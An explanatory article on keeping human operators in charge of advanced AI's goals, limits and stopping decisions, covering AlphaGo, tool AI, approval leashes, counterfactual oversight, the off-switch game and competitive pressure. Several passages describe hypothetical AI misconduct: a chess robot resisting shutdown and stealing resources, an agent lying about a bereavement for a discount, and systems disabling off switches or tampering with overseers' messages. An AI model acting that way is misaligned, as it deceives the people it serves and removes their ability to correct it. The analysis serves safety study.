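# Keeping human operators in charge of advanced AI's high-level choices as an interim safety measure

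## What it means for people to keep the high-level choices

Some proposals for making advanced artificial intelligence (AI) safer would leave its high-level choices to people. A human operator, meaning the person or group who runs the system and can direct or stop it, would choose its goal, task, opponent or target, resources, limits and when to stop, and the system would work out the steps. Supporters intend this as an interim arrangement until someone has shown that the system is safe without it.

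How much safety this would give, and how long it could last, are open questions. Both depend on a division of labour that is easiest to see in games, where for decades programs have picked the moves and people have picked the opponent.

### A program at a match

In March 2016, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, AlphaGo, played five games in Seoul against Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the history of the game. Google DeepMind (2016) announced the terms about two weeks ahead. The two would play without handicap under Chinese rules, with 7.5 points of compensation for the player who moves second. Each side would have two hours per game, then three extra periods of 60 seconds. The prize was one million dollars, which would go to charity if AlphaGo won. DeepMind's staff also chose the hardware, and gave AlphaGo about as much computing power as it had in an earlier match against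 the European champion, Fan Hui. AlphaGo won four games to one, and Google's *AlphaGo’s ultimate challenge* confirmed that the prize would go to UNICEF and other charities.

People kept making such choices during the match. The rules required a random draw of colours for the fifth game, but Lee asked to play black, and Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder and chief executive, agreed.

Long before the match in Seoul, the designers had also chosen AlphaGo's goal, which was to maximize its probability of winning, regardless of the margin. It would choose a line of play with a 99 per cent chance of winning by a point and a half over one with an 80 per cent chance of winning by 20 points. This is why some of its late moves looked like blunders to commentators.

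AlphaGo chose only its moves and whether to resign, as it did in the fourth game. Etzioni (2017) described the same limit in *Is Artificial Intelligence Good or Evil?*, a lecture he gave as head of the Allen Institute for AI, saying that AlphaGo chooses its next move but cannot decide to play another game. He treated intelligence and autonomy as separate scales, with AlphaGo high on the first and close to zero on the second. Self-driving cars are similar, he said, because they "don't decide where to go".

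Two features of AlphaGo's design, unrelated to how well it plays, explain why it did not choose Lee as its opponent. At each turn it could only make a legal move or resign, so it had no way to select a different opponent. Its objective also referred only to the game in progress. Such a program looks for the move *m* that maximizes P(win | position, *m*), and the opponent is fixed during that search. A designer could change this, and developers have automated the choice of opponents in training.

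### If the program could choose its opponent

Suppose a program wins 99 per cent of its games against player A and 55 per cent against player B. Its owners tell it to win as many games as it can and let it choose its opponent. It picks A, because it will probably win more games that way. The owners wanted a close match, but they get a one-sided one.

The instruction to maximise wins worked well enough while people chose the opponent, because against B it meant playing as well as possible. The same instruction gives a useless result once the list of options grows, even though nothing has malfunctioned.

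The owners could try to fix the instruction by making a win over B worth more than a win over A. The program will switch to B only if a win over B is worth more than 1.8 times as much (99/55). If they make it worth twice as much, B yields 1.10 points a game against 0.99 for A, and the program picks B. But suppose a win over a new player, C, is also worth 2 points, and C's style suits the program so well that it wins 90 per cent of the time. C yields 1.80 points a game, so the program picks C and the games are one-sided again. The owners can keep refining their definition of a worthy opponent, or they can keep choosing the opponent themselves, without having to put everything they want from one into a formula.

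*Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016) gives a textbook example of the same fault. A robot vacuum cleaner is told to clean up as much dirt as possible and can empty its own container, so it repeatedly dumps the dirt on the floor and cleans it up again. Its designers should have asked for a clean floor. The paper adds that a correct specification can be harder to write than correct code, and that nobody can formally prove that a specification captures what people want.

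The AI researcher Steve Omohundro (2008) argued that a chess-playing robot would resist being turned off and would acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety, unless its designers took special care. In *Rational agents have universal drives*, Omohundro (2013) specified the robot's goal as winning as many games as possible "against good players". He argued that an unplugged robot wins no more games, so a robot that maximises expected wins has reason to prevent anyone from unplugging it. It also has reason to get more computing power, which would improve its play, and money, which would buy chess books and tutors, by theft if theft works. Nothing in the goal counts against any of this. The robot would therefore interfere with two decisions meant for its operators, when it stops and what resources it uses, in order to achieve a goal that people gave it.

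*The fantasies around “basic AI drives”* (2018), a post on the Responsible Intelligent Systems research project's blog, replies that people define the space of possibilities a chess program searches, and that the program's goal has no meaning outside that space. Breaking into a bank is not a chess move, the post argues, and more computing power will not make it one. But the post grants that if designers widen the space to include actions in the world, they can expect the program to find the tactics Omohundro fears. Its example is a military drone taught to play chess, whose makers should not be surprised when it kills its opponent.

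The reply succeeds for AlphaGo, which had no goal beyond the game and could act only on the board. It offers little reassurance about an AI agent, a system that carries out many steps by itself with tools such as a browser or a command line. The central question is which actions the system can take, and the two sides are closer on that than they sound. An operator who gives such an agent a goal has not yet decided whether it may rent more computers to reach that goal, and if nobody decides, the agent will make that choice as one of its steps.

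Operators therefore have to decide, for each task, where high-level choices end and steps begin. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960), the mathematician who founded cybernetics, already distinguished several levels of decision in chess: tactics, strategy, the general considerations behind the strategy, and the question of how much of the record of past games still applies. He noted that each level requires studying a longer past than the one below it. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, describe a hierarchy in which lower-level goals serve higher-level ones. They define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and they hold that people can lose it at a lower level without losing it at a higher one. For example, DeepMind's engineers could not have predicted AlphaGo's next move, but they still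 ran the match.

### In, on and out of the loop

Engineers have a vocabulary for how closely a person takes part in a machine's decisions. Hobbs and Li (2023), in *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control*, set it out for aircraft and spacecraft:

- With a *human in the loop*, the system takes no action until a person has approved it. This suits separate decisions with long intervals between them, such as planning a trajectory.
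- With a *human on the loop*, the system acts by itself while a person receives reports, gives guidance and can intervene. This suits work in which people decide too slowly to approve each action, or in which nobody needs them to.
- With the human *out of the loop*, the system observes and acts independently, perhaps after some initial guidance. This may suit places where regular communication is impossible.

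Terms such as "in the loop" and "out of the loop" describe a person's part in a particular decision, so more than one can apply to the same system. In Seoul, people were in the loop for the choice of opponent, rules and time limits, but out of the loop for the moves. Saying that a whole system "has a human in the loop" therefore doesn't specify which decisions the person approves.

Approving every step takes far more time than making only the high-level choices. AlphaGo made 517 moves in the five games. If a person had spent one minute approving each move, the approvals would have taken more than eight and a half of the ten hours of main playing time that the program had for the whole match. The high-level choices required only a few decisions, nearly all of them before the first game.

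A person approving AlphaGo's moves would also have needed to tell good moves from bad ones. Most professionals would not have considered move 37 in the second game. A reviewer who trusted his own judgement might well have rejected it, while one who deferred to the program would have added a minute's delay without providing a check. Aja Huang, a strong amateur on the DeepMind team, placed every stone for AlphaGo, but he only carried out the program's decisions, so his presence did not put a human in the loop.

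Making only the high-level choices takes little effort, but it leaves operators knowing less about what is going on. Wiener gave the example of a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity. The owner can stop production whenever he likes, but he goes bankrupt from unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped six months earlier. Wiener compared this to ataxia, a condition in which a patient's muscles work but he cannot stand because he gets no feedback about their position. Speed makes the problem worse, since a machine may finish before people have understood what it was doing. Wiener concluded that if operators cannot interfere once the machine has started, they had better be quite sure that they have given it the purpose they really want.

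An operator who decides when the AI should stop needs reports good enough to make that decision. Chin and colleagues include this in their definition of control, which requires a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, and the ability to reset goals after the start. By their definition, an operator who chose the goal at the start but cannot change it later has kept very little control.

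### Competence and authority

One reason to leave a choice with a person is competence, meaning that the person would decide better than the machine. Another is authority, meaning that the person has the right to set the goal, even if the machine would be better at pursuing it.

People may not stay better than machines at making high-level choices. Wiener wrote when chess machines played a fair amateur game, and he thought the human brain was much better at "the higher areas of logic". He expected the brain to remain superior at some level for a long time, though that level might keep moving upwards. Within about sixty years, machines had surpassed people at choosing moves in Go. A later version of AlphaGo beat the top-ranked player, Ke Jie, by three games to none in May 2017, and a person who overruled such a program's moves would usually have made them worse.

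The New Atlantis describes a tournament among two dozen of the strongest chess engines, which play without human help. Each engine had fifteen minutes on the clock per game, the weaker ones were eliminated in stages, and the last two played two hundred games for the title. No person could have improved the play, but people still chose the opponents and planned the contest, because its purpose was to answer a question they had asked.

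Etzioni's remarks on weapons illustrate the difference between the two reasons. He granted that intelligence in a weapon could prevent mistakes that now kill civilians, but he still objected to a weapon that makes a life-or-death decision without a human in the loop. That objection would hold however accurate the weapon became. Russell and colleagues, by contrast, propose research on how to apply human judgment efficiently "to the highest-value decisions". This is an argument for using scarce human judgment where it does the most good, and it would no longer hold if the machine's judgment became better even for those decisions.

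Hobbs and Li discuss the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, which has been in service on F-16 fighters since 2014. When a pilot is about to hit the ground, the system takes the controls, rolls the wings level and pulls up. It is more reliable than the pilot in that last moment, and Hobbs and Li report that it has saved 13 pilots. Its designers nevertheless ranked its duties in the order "do no harm, do not interfere, prevent collisions". The pilot stays in charge of the mission, and the system acts only after the point at which a human pilot would already have pulled up.

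It is harder to say whether authority can also expire. On the view that skill at a task gives no right to decide what the task is for, advances in machines cannot affect that authority. But people can formally hold authority and still lose the ability to use it. Wiener compared this to slavery. Masters want a slave to be both intelligent and subservient, but no slave can be completely both. He supposed that a clever Greek slave must often have dominated the actions of a less intelligent Roman owner. An operator who depends on the system for his view of the options may be in the Roman's position, even if he signs every order himself.

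The two reasons also overlap, because choosing a goal well means foreseeing its consequences. The makers of the vacuum cleaner had every right to set its goal, but they set it badly. A machine that predicts consequences better than its operators could help them say what they want, but it would also gain influence over what they ask for. I think most operators would find that trade too tempting to refuse, and they would still formally be in charge.

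### What "interim" can mean

An interim arrangement can end in at least three ways. One is on a set date. Anyone can check whether the date has passed, but that doesn't show whether the system has become safe.

The arrangement may instead last until the system passes a test. Hobbs and Li describe an engineering example called run time assurance, in which a simple monitor that engineers fully understand checks the output of a complex controller and corrects any command that would break a safety limit. They consider it the most likely near-term way to certify advanced controllers "until technology advances enough" to prove the properties of neural networks, the trained models inside such controllers. When the arrangement ends then depends on evidence, and it may never end if nobody finds the proof. People must also decide what the test is and whether the system has passed, because these are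 high-level choices too, and letting the system make them would already end the arrangement.

Human control over high-level choices may also erode without anyone deciding to end it. The system might begin to suggest goals as well as steps, and because its suggestions are usually good, the operator reads them less closely each month. The operator still formally makes the choice, so counting approvals would not reveal the change. Detecting it requires recording how often operators refuse or alter the system's proposals, and whether they had the information and time to do so.

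## Proposed arrangements and the safety they would give

Four proposals would keep people in charge of an AI's high-level choices. They guard against different dangers, and they differ widely in how much work they require from the operator. In one, a person reads every plan and carries it out himself. In another, people look at one decision in 100,000.

### An AI that only reports

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made the case for tool AI in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012). The essay criticised an organisation that worked on risks from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all mental tasks. Karnofsky described two programs that both calculate which action would maximise some parameter, given a fixed set of data. An agent then carries out that action, while a tool only shows it to the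 user, along with its likely intermediate outcomes and other actions that score well.

Karnofsky's example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and shows the best one. The driver can follow it, change the settings or ignore it. He argued that such a program has no reason to trick anyone, because it gains nothing if the driver takes the route. He thought that nearly all software could work this way, since programmers can leave out the step that acts on a result if they can separate it from the calculation.

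Karnofsky had already proposed the idea to Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who supported the institute. In their exchange, published as Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011), Tallinn pointed out that someone could easily undo the arrangement by connecting a trivial "master" program that keeps asking the tool for the best action and then performs it. His example was a program that asks which data to send over the internet to minimise the oxygen in the atmosphere. Karnofsky answered that Google Maps doesn't drive a car unless somebody connects the car to it, which he called "neither easy nor tempting to any reasonable person".

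That answer looks weaker now. Today's AI agents consist of a model that proposes the next step and a program that executes it, which is roughly what Tallinn described. Gwern Branwen argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that competition favours agents. Karnofsky also came to take the risks of advanced AI more seriously. He had guessed that experts had strong reasons not to worry, and that the difference between tools and agents might be one of them. *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (Karnofsky, 2016) explains that getting to know the field changed his view.

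Leaving the high-level choices to people offers no protection from people who choose badly or maliciously, even if the AI remains a tool. Karnofsky conceded to Tallinn that a very capable tool would be "enormously dangerous" because it would help its user get whatever the user wanted. He worried more about a person using it to gain control of the world than about the program running amok.

Karnofsky also described how the arrangement could end. A tool might need to collect more data, which is already a kind of action. At first it would only propose what to collect, and programmers would drop particular steps of human review once it was clear that those steps worked. A system administrator who commented on Karnofsky's essay described the same progression in ordinary work, which was to write something that answers a question and, once it answers reliably, let it act with as little human input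 as possible. The administrator had learned to do this safely only through long experience and many errors, and still got surprises.

### Approval that requires understanding

In a short talk, *Keeping Humans in the Loop* (2023), OpenAI co-founder John Schulman proposed a "leash" for AI systems that do act. The AI would have to ask a person for approval before any consequential action. Schulman's examples were large transactions and decisions that significantly affect somebody, such as firing an employee. The person would have to understand the reasons for the action and its costs and benefits, rather than just click "okay". The AI might need to teach the person the background first, and even quiz them to check that they had learned it.

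Approval of this kind is slow. If teaching and testing take half an hour per action, an operator can approve only 16 actions in an eight-hour day. How well the arrangement works therefore depends almost entirely on how the developers define "consequential". A narrow definition lets harmful actions through without approval, but broadening it creates a queue that operators will want to shorten.

Schulman was addressing a different problem from Karnofsky's. He assumed that developers had largely solved alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what their developers intend, but still expected strong economic pressure to let AI run companies, and perhaps armies and governments, because it thinks faster than people and is easier to manage. The leash would slow that transfer of power.

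He thought developers could start at once, since an assistant that asks before spending money or handing over a password also protects its user from fraud. But he called his idea deeply flawed. People would press to remove human control because it slows things down. He thought a more serious flaw was that regulators, once involved, would be pressured to stop AI from doing things it should do. He compared this to the New York subway, which still has conductors because their union lobbied for them. He gave no date or test for ending human control.

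### Predicting what a person would say

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed a form of oversight that takes far less of people's time. He calls it a *human in the counterfactual loop*. Whenever the system needs a person's judgement, it predicts what the person would say if consulted and uses that prediction as if it were the person's answer. At random, with a very small probability such as 0.001 per cent, it also sends the decision and its context to a person, who may answer long afterwards.

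At this rate, a system that makes ten million such decisions a day needs 100 consultations (10,000,000 × 0.00001). If each takes five minutes, one person can handle them in a little over eight hours. Reviewing all ten million at the same pace would take more than 100,000 people working eight-hour days.

The consultations keep the overseers in practice and give the predictor examples to learn from, but they rarely catch uncommon mistakes. Suppose the predictor gets one decision in 10,000 wrong, in a way that any person would notice. The system then makes 1,000 such mistakes a day, but a person sees one only about every 100 days, by which time the system has made about 100,000.

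Christiano accepted that the predictor could err. He suggested testing it by recording the circumstances of some decisions, letting people deliberate on them at length, and then checking whether the AI or a person deciding on the spot had better predicted what they concluded. If the AI did better, he thought, the objection to automated decisions would be substantially weaker. That follows if people keep the high-level choices because of their competence, but someone who thinks people have a right to make those choices will still object to replacing their decisions with accurate forecasts.

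### Keeping three properties apart

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, would limit which systems developers may build. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), he defines AGI as the combination of high autonomy, broad generality and high intelligence, and wants governments to prevent developers from combining all three at or above the level of the most capable people. He would cap the computing power used to train and run AI. Developers who combined the three properties would be strictly liable for any harm, while makers of more limited systems would have some protection from that liability.

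*Engineering the future*, a chapter of *Keep The Future Human*, gives examples of systems Aguirre would allow. A program that bids in auctions is autonomous but neither general nor very capable. A small language model is general but weak and passive, and AlphaGo is highly capable but narrow. Systems that combine two of the three properties (autonomy, generality and high capability) are more useful but riskier, and would take major efforts to manage. Aguirre compares an AI tool to a chainsaw, which is dangerous to use carelessly, and contrasts it with a pet tiger.

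Aguirre calls for meaningful human control, by which he means that people must make the key decisions themselves and that any autonomous part must come with a guarantee that limits what it can do. Such a guarantee would state the probability of a failure and give a reason to believe that number, as engineers already do in other safety-critical fields. The best reason would be a mathematical proof, for instance that a person can always shut the system down. Programmers can now prove simple properties of quite short programs, and he hopes AI will help them do the same for much larger ones.

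Aguirre means these limits to last, unlike an arrangement that ends when one system passes a test. Humanity might one day choose to lift them, but only by a deliberate collective decision, and only once it had the scientific knowledge and institutions to do so safely. He admits that some cures for diseases would arrive later, and considers this a real loss. But he argues that almost everyone can still have the benefits if people wait, whereas a hasty mistake could be irreversible.

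### When it pays to ask a person

Karnofsky, Schulman and Christiano all rely on a person's judgement to improve the result. How long it does so depends on how often the person and the system make mistakes. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, studied this with a game between a person and a robot. The robot has a plan but is not certain how much it is worth to the person. It can carry out the plan at once, switch itself off, or announce the plan and wait for the person to either let it proceed or switch the robot off. The robot's only aim is to do as well as possible for the person.

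For example, a plan might be worth +10 with probability *p* and −10 otherwise, while switching off is worth 0. The person misjudges the plan with probability *e*, whether it is good or bad.

- Acting at once is worth 10*p* − 10(1 − *p*) = 10(2*p* − 1) on average.
- Deferring to the person is worth 10*p*(1 − *e*) − 10(1 − *p*)*e* = 10(*p* − *e*), because the person allows a good plan with probability 1 − *e* and a bad one with probability *e*.

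Deferring is better than acting when *p* − *e* is greater than 2*p* − 1, that is, when *e* is below 1 − *p*. So deferring is better only while the person misjudges plans less often than the robot proposes bad ones. If the plan is more likely bad than good, the robot's alternative is to switch itself off, and deferring is better while *e* is below *p*. The table gives the values for a person who is wrong one time in ten.

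| Chance that the plan is good (*p*) | Value of acting at once | Value of deferring (*e* = 0.10) | Deferring pays while *e* is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 2.0 | 5.0 | 0.40 |
| 0.80 | 6.0 | 7.0 | 0.20 |
| 0.90 | 8.0 | 8.0 | 0.10 |
| 0.95 | 9.0 | 8.5 | 0.05 |

The operator is equally good in every row. Asking him gains three points when *p* is 0.6 but loses half a point when *p* is 0.95, only because the robot's plans have improved. On this reasoning, nobody can set the length of the arrangement in years, because it stops helping when the system's error rate falls below the operator's, which could take decades or a few months. Any drawback to asking makes it stop helping sooner. If the delay takes away half a point, then at *p* = 0.95 even an operator who never errs adds nothing.

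Human approval remains worthwhile for longer when a bad plan would do more harm. Suppose a bad plan loses 1,000 points instead of 10, and the person still errs one time in ten. Acting without asking is then better only once the plan is good about 99.9 per cent of the time, instead of 90 per cent. So operators have reason to keep requiring their approval for choices that could end in disaster long after they have stopped checking routine ones. Many of those will be high-level choices, but a single step, such as deleting a database, can also be disastrous.

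Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that a robot that is unsure whether its plan is good always gains by deferring to a person who never errs. If the robot is certain of the plan's value, it has no reason to defer to anyone less reliable. They give the example of an autonomous car taking a toddler to preschool. It would be irresponsible to give the toddler an off switch, because the car has a good estimate of what it should do and the toddler does not.

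They also derived a formula for the gain from deferring when the robot's belief about the plan's value follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ²:

gain = σ² E[π′] − |μ| Pr(C)

Here π is the probability that the person lets the plan go ahead, and π′ measures how quickly that probability rises as the plan's true value rises. Pr(C) is the probability that the person overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is large when the robot is very uncertain and the person's answers track the plan's true value. The second is what the robot would expect to lose if the person overruled it at random. As the robot learns what the person wants, its uncertainty, σ², shrinks and it has less reason to ask.

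This model optimistically assumes that people make mistakes mostly when little is at stake. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) dropped that assumption, along with the assumption of a normal distribution. It showed that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics, for any belief and any pattern of human error.

### What the calculation assumes

The result holds only if the robot in the game has the person's interests as its goal. Suppose the robot instead gets 10 points whenever the plan goes ahead, whether or not it is good for the person. With *p* = 0.6 and *e* = 0.1, the person would stop the plan 42 per cent of the time, so the robot gets 10 points by acting and an average of 5.8 by asking. Better judgement on the person's part would not make asking the better choice, since someone who never erred would still stop the plan 40 per cent of the time. Omohundro's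 chess robot would also do better by not giving a person the chance to stop it.

The calculation also assumes that the robot knows *p*. An overconfident robot that puts *p* at 0.95 when the true figure is 0.6 will act without asking, because it expects 9 points from acting and 8.5 from asking a person who errs one time in ten. In fact, acting earns 2 points on average, and asking would have earned 5.

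Designers cannot solve this by making the robot doubt everything. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot becomes less useful when it is more uncertain than the evidence warrants, and that the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from. They also noted that the robot in their game can learn about the person's wishes only from the off switch. If it had another source, it might disable the switch, learn what it needed and then decide for itself.

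### Safe goals and harmful steps

An agent can take harmful steps even when its operator has chosen a harmless goal. Suppose an operator asks an agent to find the cheapest flight to Rome next Friday, lets it spend up to 200 euros and tells it to stop once it has a ticket. The agent finds an airline that offers bereaved passengers a discount, so it falsely reports a death in the operator's family. The operator chose the goal, the resources and the stopping point, but none of those choices prevented the lie. In several incidents in 2026, AI agents went much further beyond the tasks people had given them.

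Karnofsky would answer that a tool shows its plan, including the intermediate outcomes, before anything happens, so the operator would see the false claim and strike it out. This works for a five-step plan. But one commenter on Karnofsky's essay objected that with long plans, people might carry out complicated instructions without really understanding them, and could even take over the world for the AI without knowing it. Another commenter made the same point under *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, a post that reprints this part of the essay, with a joke in which a user asks the tool for peace on earth, presses Enter to approve its plan, and two years later only the crickets are left.

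Under Schulman's leash, the agent would need approval for the false claim if it counted as consequential. A simple rule might miss it, because a cheap ticket is not a large transaction and filling in a form doesn't obviously affect anyone much.

Christiano's arrangement handles this example better, because nobody has to list the forbidden steps in advance. The system only has to predict that the operator would object to the lie. Christiano argued that human oversight matters most where people cannot state all their goals explicitly. He gave the example of a program that buys any asset whose price it expects to rise by the next day. This rule fails if someone freezes the asset, or if the purchase is unethical or illegal. A system that predicts people's reactions might avoid such purchases without a separate rule for each.

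Aguirre would ask for a guarantee that limits what the agent can do. These guarantees are valuable but cover only the harms that somebody thought to specify. For example, a proof that the agent will never spend more than 200 euros would not show that it will never lie about a death in the family.

### Options that the system has chosen

An operator who makes every high-level choice still usually chooses among options that the system has found and described. *Tools versus agents*, a response to Karnofsky, imagines asking a tool to prevent human suffering. The tool offers two plans, one to kill everyone and the other to cure all diseases and make everyone young and immortal. Any operator could choose between those, but the choice would be much harder if both plans were a thousand pages long and the deadly one looked like a medical programme. A system that examines a million plans and displays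 three has also made most of the decision before the operator sees anything.

Karnofsky replied that a tool has no reason to slant its list, since it only reports what each action would do. Tallinn doubted that designers could easily build such a program. He told Karnofsky that a system that only answers questions may still have an implicit goal, such as maximising the probability that its answers are true. A commenter on Karnofsky's essay explained that this could be dangerous because a system that can predict the effects of its own forecasts might favour forecasts that make themselves true. For example, a forecast that a bank will fail can cause a run that makes it fail.

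Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Singularity Institute, added in the same discussion that calling a program a tool does not make its mathematics much easier to get right. He thought that if the mathematics is wrong, a tool and an agent will mostly fail in the same way. He did not completely deny that tools might be somewhat safer. The remaining disagreement is narrower than the one Karnofsky began with. It is about how much safety comes from leaving out the execution step once the system is good enough to influence the people who read its reports.

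Schulman's quiz addresses the operator's understanding directly, but the AI whose plan needs approval would also teach the lesson and might set the questions. An operator could pass after hearing only the arguments in favour. Having somebody else set the quiz, or a second system argue against the plan, would help, but either would slow approval further. Researchers have measured how often people misjudge an AI's proposals and how easily AI persuades them, and those measurements matter more here than the design of the quiz.

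Christiano replies that the system can predict what people would conclude after long thought, when no deadline or emotion distorts their judgement. But the system also supplies the context for the few cases that people do see. If that context is misleading, the predictor will learn to forecast the judgements of misled people, and the random checks will confirm that its forecasts are accurate.

Aguirre would combine several limited components, including ordinary software, in ways that people can monitor. That would make it harder for a single opaque model to control everything the operator sees. He does not claim this removes the problem, and Keep The Future Human lists personalised persuasion and manipulation among the significant threats from the tools he would allow.

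### Oversight that depends on the system's cooperation

Christiano observed that every form of oversight requires the system to "go along with it". A flexible system that set out to exclude people could do so in many ways, such as interfering with the messages they receive or with the code that responds to their answers. Oversight can succeed only if exclusion is impossible or the system has no motive for it, and Christiano thought removing the motive was more likely to work. He conceded that the predictor in his own arrangement is an additional part that can fail, but considered this minor compared with the weak points that any oversight already has. In return, oversight that takes little human time could cover the detailed steps by which a system might exclude people, which no operator would have time to review one by one.

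The off-switch game shows how the motive could disappear, because a robot that shares the person's goal and is suitably uncertain about it gains by asking. But the table shows that the same robot has reason to stop asking once it is reliable enough. After that, people can keep their veto only if the designers have given the system another reason to respect it or made the system unable to ignore it.

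Schulman's leash works only if the model cooperates, because the model itself enforces the limit. He could accept this because he assumed that alignment mostly works. If that assumption is wrong, a model that ignores its developers' other instructions may ignore the leash too. The leash is therefore best seen as a way to keep trustworthy systems from taking over decisions that people want to make, and it would be a mistake to rely on it before anyone has shown that the system is trustworthy.

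Karnofsky argues that a tool has no goals of its own and so has nothing to gain by resisting its operators. This holds only as long as the tool does in fact lack goals and nobody connects it to a program that takes actions.

Aguirre's proposal relies least on the system's good behaviour. His caps would apply before anyone trained the dangerous system, and he wants AI chip makers to build the limits into the hardware, which is feasible because there are only a handful of them. The proposal does need governments and companies to cooperate, and Aguirre writes that the political and social will for this is still missing.

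## The argument that competition removes the operator

Even an AI system that accepts every decision its operators make has to wait for those decisions, and a rival's system may not. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the independent writer Gwern Branwen argues that this difference pushes people out. Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015), in *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, a survey of proposed safeguards, argued much the same about AI that only answers questions. Their combined argument has four steps:

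1. People decide more slowly than machines.
2. As machines do the rest of a job faster, waiting for people takes up a growing share of the time.
3. Whoever stops waiting gains at the expense of rivals who still wait.
4. Each party therefore stops waiting, even if all of them would prefer that nobody did.

### From trading to warfare

Both works use the example of high-frequency trading, in which programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, too fast for a person to approve each trade. Sotala and Yampolskiy add that speed helps traders who hold investments for longer. Market prices quickly reflect many kinds of knowledge, so a trading program improves by drawing on more sources as well as by getting faster. They therefore expected financial firms to adopt most advances towards AGI quickly, leaving little opportunity to check all the decisions.

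Branwen points out that if a human overseer accounts for half the delay in each trading decision, the program can never run more than twice as fast as it does now, however much engineers improve the rest. He connects this with Knight Capital, an American trading firm that lost 440 million dollars in less than an hour in 2012 because of faulty software. He argues that no profitable firm in that business could keep many people involved in its trading decisions, so when something went wrong, people struggled to find the fault before the losses mounted.

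Trading is better evidence that competition removes people from individual steps than that it removes them from high-level choices. People no longer approve individual trades, but they still choose which strategies to run, how much money to risk and when to switch a program off. They can make most of these choices while the market is closed. But Knight Capital's loss does support Wiener's warning about machines that act faster than people can understand them.

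Sotala and Yampolskiy extend the argument to any broad field with high stakes, opponents and a need to act fast. Their examples are corporate management, fraud detection and warfare. If opponents rely on increasingly autonomous systems, they write, "one might have little choice but to give increasing amounts of control" to AI. The crews of some missile defence systems already had only seconds to accept or override the computer's plan. Corporate management fits less well, since a company rarely has to choose its strategy in seconds. People may also give up control out of desperation. Someone who is dying or losing a war might free a dangerous system, because a small chance of rescue is better than almost certain death.

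AI can displace overseers through advantages other than speed. Branwen argues that an AI that is worse in many respects may still replace a person if it is much cheaper. He also says that the US Air Force struggled to hire enough pilots to oversee its drones, and that the workload seemed to be turning those pilots into rubber stamps.

His other main argument is that agents will be more intelligent than tools, because an AI learns better if it can choose its own data, experiments and thinking time. AlphaGo first learned to predict people's moves, then rose from professional to superhuman strength by playing against itself. This is a good argument against restricting AI to giving answers, but it hardly applies when operators make only the high-level choices, because the system can freely choose steps such as its next training game while a person sets its goal.

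Operators can also stay in place without having much effect. Sotala and Yampolskiy note that operators might lack the time, opportunity, motivation, intelligence or confidence to check an AI's advice. Their example is APACHE, a medical program whose advice doctors may find hard to challenge once the profession trusts it. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that supervision may even wear down the skills it requires.

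### What waiting costs

Amdahl's law, a rule from computer design, gives the speed-up of a whole job when only part of it gets faster. Let *h* be the human share, the fraction of the job's original duration taken by the human steps that people keep, and suppose AI does the rest *k* times faster. The job then takes *h* + (1 − *h*)/*k* of its original time, so

speed-up = 1 / (*h* + (1 − *h*)/*k*)

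However fast the AI becomes, the speed-up never exceeds 1/*h*.

In a job that used to last 40 hours, approving every step might take half of that time (*h* = 0.5), while making only the high-level choices might take one hour (*h* = 0.025). If AI does the rest of the work *k* times faster, a rival with no human steps finishes in 40/*k* hours, which is faster by a factor of 1 − *h* + *hk*. The shares are illustrative, but the rival's advantage grows with *k* for any *h* above zero.

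| Speed of the AI (*k*) | Speed-up, approving every step | Speed-up, high-level choices only | Rival's lead over approving every step | Rival's lead over high-level choices only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.8 | 8.2 | 5.5 | 1.2 |
| 100 | 2.0 | 28.8 | 50.5 | 3.5 |
| 1,000 | 2.0 | 38.5 | 500.5 | 26.0 |

Keeping only the high-level choices for the operator adds little delay at first, whereas having the operator approve every step wastes most of the AI's speed from the start. At *k* = 10, the job takes 4.9 hours compared with the rival's 4, and many customers would not mind the difference. At *k* = 1,000, it takes 62 minutes compared with the rival's less than two and a half, and the operator takes up nearly all of those 62 minutes.

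The operator still takes an hour. To hold the rival's lead at 1.2, he would have to cut that to about five and a half minutes at *k* = 100, and to about half a minute at *k* = 1,000. Under that pressure, an operator would probably start signing without reading.

This calculation assumes that the rival's AI can make the high-level choices acceptably. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) applies the same law without that assumption and reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. In Liang's model, people must make the decisions that an AI cannot predict, so human judgement limits everyone, including the rival. A firm that drops its operator too early will finish quickly but produce something nobody wanted. If AI learns to predict what people would have chosen, however, the limit disappears and a rival can gain an advantage by removing its operator.

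The calculation also assumes that AI speeds up all the other work. Liang points out that clinical trials would still take years even if an AI designed the perfect drug in seconds. If half of the 40-hour job is physical work that nobody can accelerate, the operator's hour makes the job at most 5 per cent longer than the rival's (21 hours against 20), however fast the AI becomes. Competition on speed should therefore threaten operators much sooner in trading or programming than in drug development.

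### Losing influence while keeping the decisions

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people as a whole could lose influence even if no AI system seeks power. They say people steer the economy, culture and the state partly through deliberate choices, such as how to vote or what to buy, and partly because these systems need people. Firms need workers, who then spend their wages, and states need taxpayers and soldiers. For over a century, about 60 per cent of US gross domestic product has gone to pay for labour. If AI does the work instead, money stops flowing mainly to workers, and a state funded by taxes on AI profits has little reason to represent its citizens.

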